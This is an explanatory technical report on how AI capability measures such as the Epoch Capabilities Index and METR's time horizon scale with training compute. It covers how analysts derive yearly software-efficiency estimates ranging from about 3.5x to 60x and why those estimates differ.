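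A flexible curve nearly always fits the data it was fitted to better than a straight line does, so Nguyen and Fithian judged the curves on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each curve to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. Keeping families whole matters because a curve fitted to one task in a family would have an unfair advantage in predicting results on its near-copies.

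Nguyen and Fithian scored the predictions in four ways. One score heavily penalises confident mistakes, and another averages the squared gap between predicted probability and result. The other two directly measure how well a curve places the 50% and 80% horizons. They applied each score with three ways of weighting tasks and families, which gave 12 comparisons. Both spline versions beat the straight line in all 12, even though they used the version of the straight line that had done best in METR's own tests, which has one slope for all models.

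The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the straight line cuts across the flat stretch. For most individual models, the difference was too uncertain to establish, and the curves were nearly the same for the strongest ones. So there is good evidence that the flat stretch is a feature of METR's tasks, but correcting for it changes little about the newest models. METR had tried splines earlier, but they fit no better than the straight line, probably because METR fitted a separate spline for each model with too little data.

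Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the abilities themselves, without converting them to human time. After they chose a zero and a unit to match METR's chart, the abilities almost coincided with METR's log horizons (R² = 0.996) and were visibly closer to them than the horizons from the spline were.

This happens because the two versions convert ability into time differently. A model's 50% horizon is the task length whose difficulty matches its ability. With a straight line, the log horizon is α / β, while with the spline, the horizon is the time at which f equals α / β. In the flat stretch, the spline therefore turns small differences in ability between models into large differences in time. The abilities themselves hardly depend on the version, because a model's ability reflects its results on every task and the flat stretch covers only part of the range.

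So METR's chart is close to a plot of ability with minutes on the axis. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if difficulty isn't linear in log time, the plotted quantity shouldn't be called a time horizon, although it may still be a good measure of ability. Ability is probably the better choice for fits against compute. The more accurate horizons rise steeply between 2 and 30 minutes, so a compute slope measured on models in that range would be too high for the frontier. The estimated efficiency gain would then be too low, as in the upper rows of the table above.

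The same problem could appear among tasks longer than 30 hours, the longest in this analysis. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising in a straight line beyond that length. If it leveled off again, a small gain in ability would raise horizons sharply, while if it rose steeply, progress would appear to stall.

### From the index to the time horizon

The index and the time horizon could rank models identically and still disagree about the distances between them. If the log horizon is a linear function of the index, however, equal steps on one are equal steps on the other. Ho and colleagues fitted such a function, on their original scale:

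horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The estimated time horizon is 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and three hours for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65. Each rise of 0.19 units in capability doubles the estimated horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a doubling corresponded to roughly 5 points on the public scale.

Ho and colleagues fitted the function to a random 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the other 40%, where the R² was 0.85. They also tried predicting log horizons from the logit of the score on a single benchmark. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, surprisingly for a test of fixing software, had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon.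 FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

Only about two dozen models had both an index value and a time horizon, so the test set contained about ten. A different random split could have given a noticeably different R². The comparison with single benchmarks is also uneven, because each benchmark covered a different, usually smaller, set of models.

Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two measures of capability will correlate strongly across several years of releases. Even with a much larger sample, a high R² would show that both measures rise over time, but it would be little evidence that they rise in proportion. Suppose eleven models lie at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 on one scale, and that a second scale matches the first up to 5 and then rises twice as fast. The R² between the two is 0.97. In the example above, a doubling in steepness turned an efficiency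 gain of 3.3x into one of 45x, and an R² of 0.85 can't rule out a bend of that size.

A more demanding test would compare models released at about the same time, or models of different sizes from one family, so that the common trend couldn't produce the correlation. Changes in the speed of progress provide another check, because if the index is a linear function of the log horizon, both must speed up by the same factor at the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% on the index in April 2024 and by 40% on the time horizon in October 2024. Taken literally, these figures mean that a doubling of the horizon corresponded to about a third more index points after both changes than before them.

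These estimates are too uncertain to take literally. Ho and colleagues found closer agreement, with the index speeding up by a factor of 1.95 and the horizon by about 1.75. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Later data also call the 5-point rule into question, but in the opposite direction. Epoch AI finds that the index frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. On METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, horizons since 2024 have doubled every 88.6 days, or 4.1 times a year. That works out to 3.4 index points per doubling, or 4.2 using the older suite's doubling time of 108.9 days. The periods don't match exactly, but much of the difference comes from METR's choice of tasks, which affects the conversion between the scales as much as the models do.

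Predicting time horizons for new models is a harder test of the map from index to horizon than fitting old ones. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* applied the same approach to Anthropic's own version of the index and found an R² above 0.99 for log 50% horizons. It predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. METR tested an early version of the model, while Anthropic's index value was for the version it launched in April 2026. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the two versions differed substantially on some cybersecurity tasks, so the miss doesn't refute the map. The follow-up also shows that the predictions are sensitive to how the index is calculated. When Anthropic recalculated it with 11 evaluations instead of 25, the predicted 50% horizon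 for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 hours to 33.8.

Agreement between the two measures would only partly support treating equal steps on each scale as equal progress. Both rely on logistic curves, so they could share an error from that assumption, and the index now includes METR's results among its inputs.

If the map from Ho and colleagues' scale to log horizons were linear, switching scales would change only the zero and the unit, so the same models would still give the same estimate of efficiency gains from software progress. If the estimates differ by more than noise can explain, the map must bend somewhere between the models used to estimate the slope and those at the frontier.

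## How steeply each measure rises with compute

The main estimates of how steeply the index and the time horizon rise with compute come from families of downloadable models released in 2023 and 2024. None of those families includes a reasoning model.

### Why researchers compare models within a family

Suppose capability rises linearly with the log of effective compute, with a true slope of k, and that each year training compute grows fivefold and software becomes three times as efficient. In natural logs, compute then rises by 1.6 a year and efficiency by 1.1, so capability rises by 2.7k a year. A line fitted to models from different years against training compute alone has a slope of 2.7k / 1.6, or about 1.7k, because it includes the gains from software.

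The bias in real data is smaller, because developers release small and large models in the same year. Ho and colleagues got a slope of 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24) from all models with compute estimates, and an average slope of 0.168 from model families. When they fitted compute and release date together, the results implied a slope of about 0.12. Compute rises with release date, so a regression can't reliably separate their contributions to the gain.

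Comparing models from one developer doesn't isolate the effect of compute either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th, even after adjusting for developer and release period. A family of models with the same algorithms and data comes closer to an experiment in which only compute changes.

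### The slope of the index

Ho and colleagues fitted C = k ln F + b to three Llama families of four models each, where C is capability on their original scale and F is training compute. When they kept distilled models in the data, they also included Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

| Models | Slope k | Capability gained from tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
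| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Mean of the three | 0.168 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| All models pooled | 0.22 | 0.51 |

At the mean slope, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units, or roughly 9 to 11 points on the public scale. That is about eight months of progress at the capability frontier.

A slope estimated from only four models is sensitive to small measurement errors. Compute rises about 50-fold, or 3.9 natural log units, from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.1 405B. If the measured capability gap between them is off by 0.1 units, the slope is off by about 0.026, a fifth of its value.

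Llama 3.1 affects the average most because its slope is much lower than the other two. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and trust this family less, but saw no strong reason to exclude it. One possible explanation is that the smaller models benefited from the largest one. If the smallest model had learned from the largest one's outputs, and this had helped as much as tripling its compute, a true slope of 0.168 would look like 0.12. As far as Ho and colleagues know, however, Meta didn't distill the smaller Llama 3.1 models.

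The slope would fall by the same amount if the largest model had wasted two thirds of its compute. According to a comment on the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Llama 3.1-405B is widely believed to have made up for poor algorithms with a lot of compute. This is reported opinion, not a measurement, but it would explain the low slope.

### The slope of the time horizon

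Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the corresponding slope for time horizons from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. The resulting 30 data points come from far fewer than 30 models, because the same Qwen model can appear under several benchmarks.

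They then fitted

ln h = constant + γ × ln F

where h is the 50% time horizon. Each combination of model family and benchmark has its own constant, but all of them share the slope γ. This slope is an elasticity, the percentage change in the horizon for a 1% change in compute. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants left over (R² = 0.906), across about four orders of magnitude of compute.

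Their estimate of γ is about 0.454, so ten times as much compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much compute. This relationship is a power law, meaning that the log of the horizon is a linear function of the log of compute.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism, from work by Sinha and colleagues, that would produce such a power law. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps, and the model fails each step with probability ε. The chance of completing the whole task is (1 − ε)^n, so the longest task that the model completes with probability q has

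n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

steps. With an error rate of 1%, the model has an even chance on a task of 69 steps. If tenfold compute cuts the error rate to 0.35%, it has an even chance on 197 steps. An error rate that falls as a power of compute thus makes the horizon rise as the same power of compute.

This mechanism is too simple for METR's data. It predicts that a model's 80% horizon is ln(1/0.8) / ln 2, or 32%, of its 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it is about 10%. Real tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. The mechanism makes a power law plausible but is weak evidence that the exponent stays the same as models improve.

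### Adjusting for compute-optimal training

The points in Whitfill and colleagues' plot level off at the top, possibly because the models differ in how well they divide compute between parameters and training data. The scaling law for prediction error implies a best combination of the two for any amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out this combination in 2022 for a set of models that includes Chinchilla, and recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter.

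Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, which is nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 39 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The extra data still helped the small model, but a larger model trained on less data would have reached the same prediction error with less compute.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would give the same predicted error. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the calculation for Llama 3.1 goes roughly like this:

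| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal equivalent (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 70 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

The adjustment halves the smallest model's compute and hardly changes the others'. The compute ratio between the first and second models rises from 9 to 17, and the ratio between the second and third falls from 5.8 to 5.3. This makes the line straighter, because some of the large gain between the first two models came from a better balance of parameters and data. Across all the data, the adjustment raised the shared-slope R² to 0.949.

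The adjustment doesn't explain Llama 3.1's low slope on the index. It widens the family's range of compute from 50-fold to 90-fold, which would lower the slope by a further 13%. It is also evidence against the claim that the largest model was inefficient because of its balance of parameters and data, which wasted only about 12% of its compute. Any larger waste must have come from something else, such as poorer data or training methods.

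### Evidence that the line bends

Some levelling off remains after the adjustment. Whitfill and colleagues tested for it by replacing ln F with a more flexible term:

ln h = constant + β × (F^ρ − 1) / ρ

As ρ approaches zero, the curve becomes the straight line again. The slope at any level of compute is β × F^ρ, so it falls as compute grows if ρ is negative. The estimated ρ was negative, and the R² rose to 0.972.

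An extra parameter never worsens the fit to the same data, but this one removed almost half of the variation that the straight line left unexplained. It is unclear how far the bend continues. If ρ were −0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the slope by 11%, and a slope measured on small models would be noticeably too high for frontier ones. Whitfill and colleagues call their evidence for a constant slope limited because it comes from only two families.

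The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks probably doesn't cause the bend. It distorts horizons calculated from Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve, but METR's standard horizons stay close to a straight-line function of ability.

In 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated this using far more models. They corrected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for guessing, took the logit, and regressed it on log compute, with separate terms for three release periods and for each major developer. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, with a standard error of 0.19.

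The slope was much steeper for small models than for large ones. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median compute and found slopes of 1.10 (standard error 0.24) for the smaller half and 0.47 (standard error 0.12) for the larger half, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. These slopes can't be compared directly with k, which is in different units, but their ratio suggests that returns to compute may fall by more than half within the range of recent models.

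Errors in the compute figures could also produce much of that drop. Random errors in the variable on the horizontal axis spread the points sideways and flatten the fitted line. For example, if true log compute has a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the measured slope is 20% too low. The higher-compute half of the sample has more closed models, whose developers don't publish their compute.

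The data put GPT-4.5's compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is four times the figure The New York Times later gave for GPT-6 Astra, so it is probably much too high. In the regression, GPT-4.5 also appears inefficient relative to OpenAI's other models, as one would expect if its compute were overestimated. Mertens and colleagues confirmed their main findings without the 16 models that relied on these outside estimates, but the exact size of the bend is less certain than its direction.

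### Comparing the two slopes

In Ho and colleagues' conversion between the scales, the log of the time horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of capability. Multiplying that by the mean index slope of 0.168 gives an elasticity of 0.62, about a third higher than Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of model families. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the families that Whitfill and colleagues used, the index slopes of 0.12 and 0.15 convert to 0.44 and 0.55, which average 0.50. Whitfill and colleagues also estimated their elasticity from the adjusted compute figures, and the same adjustment would lower the converted slope for Llama 3.1 to about 0.39. The remaining gap is well within the error of either method.

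This is weaker confirmation than two independent measurements would give, because Whitfill and colleagues estimated the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores, as the index also is. Ho and colleagues also fitted the factor of 3.69 to METR's horizons. The comparison still shows that replacing the two earlier Llama families with Qwen 2.5 changes the slope more than replacing the index with the time horizon does.

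### Compute that the plots leave out

The usual compute figure for a model family covers only pretraining. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. If reinforcement learning added 20% to every model's compute, leaving it out would shift the fitted line without changing its slope. If it added a larger percentage for larger models, the measured slope would be too steep, because the usual figure would understate those models' compute the most.

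The omission matters more in comparisons between old and new models, because a new model can gain capability from reinforcement learning while its recorded compute stays the same. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much pretraining compute. Epoch AI lists this figure for tests such as GPQA and MATH, alongside an estimate by Davidson and colleagues (2023) that individual post-training techniques are usually worth between 5x and 30x. On a plot against pretraining compute, these gains all look like better software, even where developers used more compute to get them.

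The axis also omits the compute a model spends on each answer. If longer reasoning multiplies a model's time horizon by 2.8, the model moves as far up the plot as it would with ten times the training compute, but its position on the compute axis stays the same. The effects of longer reasoning and more training compute are hard to separate in historical data. In its work on acceleration, Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

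Fixing the amount of compute per answer would make comparisons fairer, but there is no obvious amount to choose. Tillman (2026) says in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving with far more compute per task than they used in training. Such a model has a different score at each budget, and may also have a different compute slope.

Distillation also leaves some of the compute behind a model off the axis. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from with about 3% of the training compute. If developers distill mainly the smaller models in a family, the slope within that family becomes flatter. In comparisons between developers, distillation can look like exceptional skill. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers do. Microsoft's Phi models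 rely heavily on synthetic data, which larger models often generate, so part of that advantage may come from uncounted compute.

Ho and colleagues removed the models they knew to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation or synthetic data. Their result changed little when they put the distilled models back, with an average slope of 0.1625 across four families. For these older families, including distilled models therefore matters less than the unexplained difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Nobody outside the companies can check whether this also holds for newer families, which use much more synthetic data.

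### Whether better software changes the slope

So far the slope has been a fixed number that software leaves alone. The strongest evidence against this assumption comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of similar size, on the same web text. They then fitted

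L − 1.9 = a × F^(−s)

to the best results at each level of compute, where L is prediction error and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove. A revised version of the paper gives s = 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, the Transformer's advantage grows as F^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute.

An efficiency gain is the same on any capability measure that depends only on prediction error. So if two designs' lines for error against compute have different slopes, their lines for the index or the log time horizon can't be parallel either.

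Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, using a trend for notable models in 2025, and added estimates for other innovations. They estimated a total gain of 21,400x since the LSTM. They attributed 846x to the Transformer and nearly 10x to a better balance of parameters and data, which together account for 91% of the total on a log scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that the same innovations are worth a total of only 155x when compute is held fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rate of progress also depends on the starting design. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models that change over time only by getting bigger. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer, as long as the series' advantage over that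 Transformer is the same at every scale.

In his article for Epoch AI, Ho objects that these figures extrapolate a trend from experiments at up to 10¹⁸ FLOP across five orders of magnitude without data. The LSTM runs used even less compute, below 10¹⁷ FLOP. The trend might change with scale, and even 2 × 10²³ FLOP is far below the compute of current frontier models.

The total depends heavily on the exponents. The revised paper gives a total of 3,360x for the compute of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, but changing the gap between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP, moves it to anywhere between 485x and 35,860x. The LSTMs also may not have had the best settings, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. The growing advantage within the experiments is good evidence that software can change the slope, but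 the totals at large scale are rough guesses.

Even if the totals are right, they don't directly affect slopes for recent models, because all the families in the estimates above use Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked four later improvements. The exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, so those improvements mostly shifted the line rather than changing its slope.

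Other changes since 2017 do seem to matter more at larger scale. An influential 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to add parameters, and advice from Hoffmann and colleagues replaced it in 2022. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, following the newer advice makes training almost no more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but about seven times as efficient at 10²³ FLOP.

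Forethought makes a similar case for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. Gundlach and colleagues had assumed a constant 2x gain from them. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, although their estimates of its size differ widely. The gain is 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The gain from some other software improvements may shrink with compute. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training data helps at small scale but stops helping with enough compute.

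The capability data don't show the slope getting steeper. Llama 3.1 has a lower slope than the two families before it, whereas growing returns to scale would produce a higher one. Whitfill and colleagues found similar slopes in two families with different algorithms. Mertens and colleagues let the compute slope differ between release periods and found no statistically significant change.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looked at the upper edge of performance among downloadable models, the score that only the best post-trained models reach with a given amount of compute. This edge followed an S-curve in log compute. On four benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a curve fitted to earlier models also described the next generation, with coverage errors of at most two percentage points. The slope and height of the edge therefore seem to have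 changed little on those tests. The result is weaker evidence about the average model, which can improve by catching up with the best.

These comparisons would probably miss a moderate change in slope, and they provide little evidence about reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because their data didn't include the compute these models use while reasoning. Forethought expects reinforcement learning to help more at larger scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and small models rarely do. Ho points to experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. But according to Forethought, no study yet gives the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning as a function of compute.

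## How the choice of measure changes the estimated efficiency gain

The main estimate of the yearly efficiency gain is about 6x using the Epoch Capabilities Index and about 3.5x using METR's time horizon. *The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still gave the range of estimates as 3x to 60x. Less of this spread comes from the choice of capability measure than from the years, models and compute slopes that analysts use.

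### The formula

Over a year, a capability measure rises partly because developers use more compute and partly because software improves. If the measure is a straight line in log compute with slope k, its yearly growth G is

G = k × c + Δb

where c is the yearly growth of ln F and Δb is the rise at fixed compute. Dividing by k and rearranging gives

g = Δb / k = G / k − c

and the efficiency gain is exp(g). G / k is the growth in log compute that would have produced the whole rise with no change in software. Subtracting c, the growth in compute that developers actually paid for, leaves the contribution of software. When the measure is the log of the time horizon, G is ln 2 divided by the doubling time in years.

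Software progress is therefore estimated as a residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that extra capital and labour don't explain. Anything that raises the measure without adding to recorded training compute is counted in g, including longer reasoning, copying a stronger model's outputs, and changes in which models the analyst includes.

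The result is again very sensitive to the slope k. If G / k is 2.6 and c is 1.35, the efficiency gain is 3.5x a year. Measuring k 10% too low raises the estimate to 4.7x.

### About 6x a year from the index

Ho and colleagues took k from the three Llama families and used it to calculate b = C − k ln F for each model with a compute estimate, leaving out models they knew to be distilled. Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 units a year. With the mean slope of 0.168, that gives

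exp(0.297 / 0.168) = exp(1.77) ≈ 5.9

or about 6x a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the yearly rise on this scale into 0.30 units from software and 0.27 from compute. In the formula's terms, G / k is then about 3.4 and c about 1.6, which corresponds to fivefold growth in compute each year.

The estimated gain depends heavily on which family the slope comes from. The table gives Ho and colleagues' results, with 95% intervals in brackets. They rounded the gains to one digit, so gains calculated from the other columns won't match exactly.

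| Slope from | k | Δb per year | Gain at the capability frontier | Gain at the efficiency frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1 to 10) | 4x (3 to 6) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2 to 10) | 8x (6 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7 to 50) | 30x (20 to 40) |

A low slope raises the estimated efficiency gain in two ways. More of the yearly rise in capability is attributed to software, which increases Δb, and each unit of Δb corresponds to more compute. Together, the intervals for the capability frontier range from 1x to 50x.

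The last column follows the models with the highest b at their release, meaning those that got the most capability out of their compute. Some were too small to set a capability record. With the mean slope, the gain among these models is about 9x a year, and the estimates range from 3x to 40x. The 9x figure measures how fast the best available software improved, including excellent software from developers with little compute. The 6x figure covers only the software behind the most capable models.

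Ho and colleagues also tried other ways of getting a slope from the same index data:

| Method | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One slope for all models, capability frontier | 2.7x | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One slope for all models, efficiency frontier | 3.5x | 2.6 to 4.8 |
| Family slopes with distilled models included | about 5x | not given |
| Compute and release date fitted together | about 20x | 7 to 40 |

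The first two gains are low because the slope for all models is too steep, and the last is high because fitting compute and date together gives a much lower slope. With the same measure, changing the method moves the estimate from 2.7x to 20x, a much larger difference than switching between the index and the time horizon makes.

### About 3.5x a year from the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to the log of the time horizon. They used their elasticity of 0.454 and estimated growth in horizons and compute from the non-Chinese models in METR's data that had compute estimates. The log gain was 1.265 a year, or about 3.5x, with a 95% interval of 0.667 to 3.614 (roughly 2x to 37x).

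They didn't print the growth of compute, but the other numbers imply it. A doubling time of seven months, the trend they cite for 2019 to 2025, makes G equal to ln 2 × 12 / 7, or 1.188 a year. Then

1.188 / 0.454 − c = 1.265

so c is about 1.352, or 3.9x more compute each year.

The interval is lopsided because the elasticity is in the denominator. With growth and compute held at these values, an elasticity of 0.59 would give the bottom of the interval, and 0.24 would give the top. The top is about ten times the central estimate, while the bottom is a little more than half of it.

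### Which input causes the difference

Ho and colleagues' conversion puts both calculations in the same units by treating each unit of capability as a rise of 3.69 in the log horizon. After conversion, the index has a slope of 0.62 and grows by 2.09 a year, equivalent to a horizon that doubles every four months. The table starts from the time-horizon estimate and replaces one input at a time with the corresponding input from the index.

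| Inputs | G | Slope | c | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon estimate | 1.19 | 0.454 | 1.35 | 3.5x |
| Growth from the index | 2.09 | 0.454 | 1.35 | 26x |
| Slope from the index | 1.19 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 1.8x |
| Compute growth from the index estimate | 1.19 | 0.454 | 1.61 | 2.7x |
| All three from the index estimate | 2.09 | 0.62 | 1.61 | 5.9x |

Only the growth of the measure raises the estimate. The steeper slope and faster compute growth both lower it, and together they offset most of that increase. The two published results look fairly close because large differences in their inputs happen to cancel.

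Much of the difference in growth comes from the periods the data cover. Ho and colleagues' main data begin in 2023, while the seven-month doubling time uses data going back to 2019, and progress was slower in the early years. On METR's original suite, horizons since 2023 doubled every 165.3 days. Using that figure in the time-horizon calculation, with everything else unchanged, raises the estimate of software progress to about 7.5x a year. This is higher than the estimate from the index, whereas the seven-month doubling time gave a lower one.

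The index is just as sensitive to dates. Ho and colleagues found that the best-fitting change in speed was in April 2024, with the frontier rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. With a slope of 0.168 and compute growing fivefold a year, the first rate gives an efficiency gain of 1.6x a year and the second gives 12x. Both estimates assume that the slope and the growth rate of compute stayed the same after the break.

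### Changing only the doubling time

To see how METR's faster recent trends would change the time-horizon estimate, we can repeat the same exercise with their shorter doubling times, keeping the elasticity at 0.454 and the yearly growth of log compute at 1.352.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Resulting yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019, original suite | 3.5x |
| 196.5 days | Models since 2019, Time Horizon 1.1 | 4.4x |
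| 130.8 days | Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 18x |
| 3.6 months | Figure that Faisal reported in 2026 | 42x |
| 88.6 days | Models since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 140x |

These calculations show how much the estimated efficiency gain depends on one input when the others are held fixed. They are not estimates of software progress, since the other inputs probably changed too.

The elasticity comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which contain no reasoning models. If extra compute lengthens the horizons of reasoning models more than it did for those families, the estimates in the later rows are too high. An elasticity of 0.74 would bring the 18x estimate back down to 3.5x, and 0.88 would do the same for the estimate based on the 3.6-month doubling time. Nobody has published an elasticity for a family of reasoning models, so there is little basis for ruling such values in or out. In the older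 families, the elasticity seemed to fall with scale, which is some evidence for a lower value that would make the later estimates too low.

Compute growth is uncertain too. In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If c were zero, the 130.8-day doubling time would imply an efficiency gain of 71x a year instead of 18x. But the usual compute figures leave out much of the reinforcement learning behind recent models, so the true c may be higher than recorded.

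### Tracking the least compute for a fixed level

An analyst can avoid slopes by fixing a level of capability and measuring how fast the minimum compute needed to reach it falls, as Hernandez and Brown did for image recognition.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the choice of benchmark and threshold could change the estimated efficiency gain by around a factor of ten. Early models can reach an easy threshold with some extra compute, so software seems to matter little. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so software seems to account for nearly all of the progress.

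In a December 2025 post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Aaron Scher applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time. Scher set thresholds five points apart and, for each one, listed every model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the log of compute over time.

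The compute needed to reach a threshold fell by 8.6x a year at 20 points, 210x at 25 and about 30,000x at 45. The median across thresholds was 16x. Scher also averaged the logs of the rates, using subjective weights that favoured thresholds with more data, and got 57x, which is the "60" in the title. Much of the difference between the median and the weighted average comes from the 45-point threshold. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25x.

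Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, came out seven and a half months later, and did better on benchmarks when it reasoned before answering. A tenfold reduction in that time is a rate of about 40x a year. But the newer model used so many more tokens in its answers that it was more expensive to run, and this extra compute offset part of the reduction in training compute.

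### The dispute over 60x

A commenter objected that the result depended largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both were reportedly trained with a great deal of compute, which compensated for poor algorithms. If such a model is the first to reach a capability threshold, the next model to reach it will look remarkably efficient even if its algorithms are ordinary.

Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B was on the efficiency frontier for only one threshold and wasn't the most influential model even there. Rerunning the analysis without the two models lowered the weighted average from 57x to 44x and left the median at 16x. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong but said this was still a large change from removing two models.

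The objection does describe a real problem, though. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same threshold with much less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Software efficiency didn't improve tenfold in that week. But even with Grok 3 excluded, the fitted line has the compute needed to reach 45 points falling by a factor of more than 3,000 a year, so something else must also be wrong with the fit, such as too few models or inaccurate compute figures.

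This method picks the model with the least recorded compute, so errors in compute figures don't cancel out. A model whose compute is underestimated by a factor of ten is likely to set a record, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the analysis. An early version of Scher's calculation gave about 200x until Scher corrected the figures for a couple of models. Missing models also matter. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although weaker models had probably passed at least the lowest of these scores earlier with less compute.

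Ho and colleagues had tried the same approach with their index. They looked at ten overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide, and found yearly reductions from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. They put this in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. Scher replied that their main method doesn't have more data, since its slope is based on 12 models from three families. Both criticisms seem right, because nobody knows the slope in the family method well and there are no long, clean records at each level for the fixed-level method to use.

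The medians of the two fixed-level studies, 10x and 16x, are much closer together than the headline figures of 6x and 60x. Scher's overall guess for the coming year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. The commenter thought 3x was too low for this quantity and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over a year at one threshold, and by the end the two disagreed mostly about what to call the quantity.

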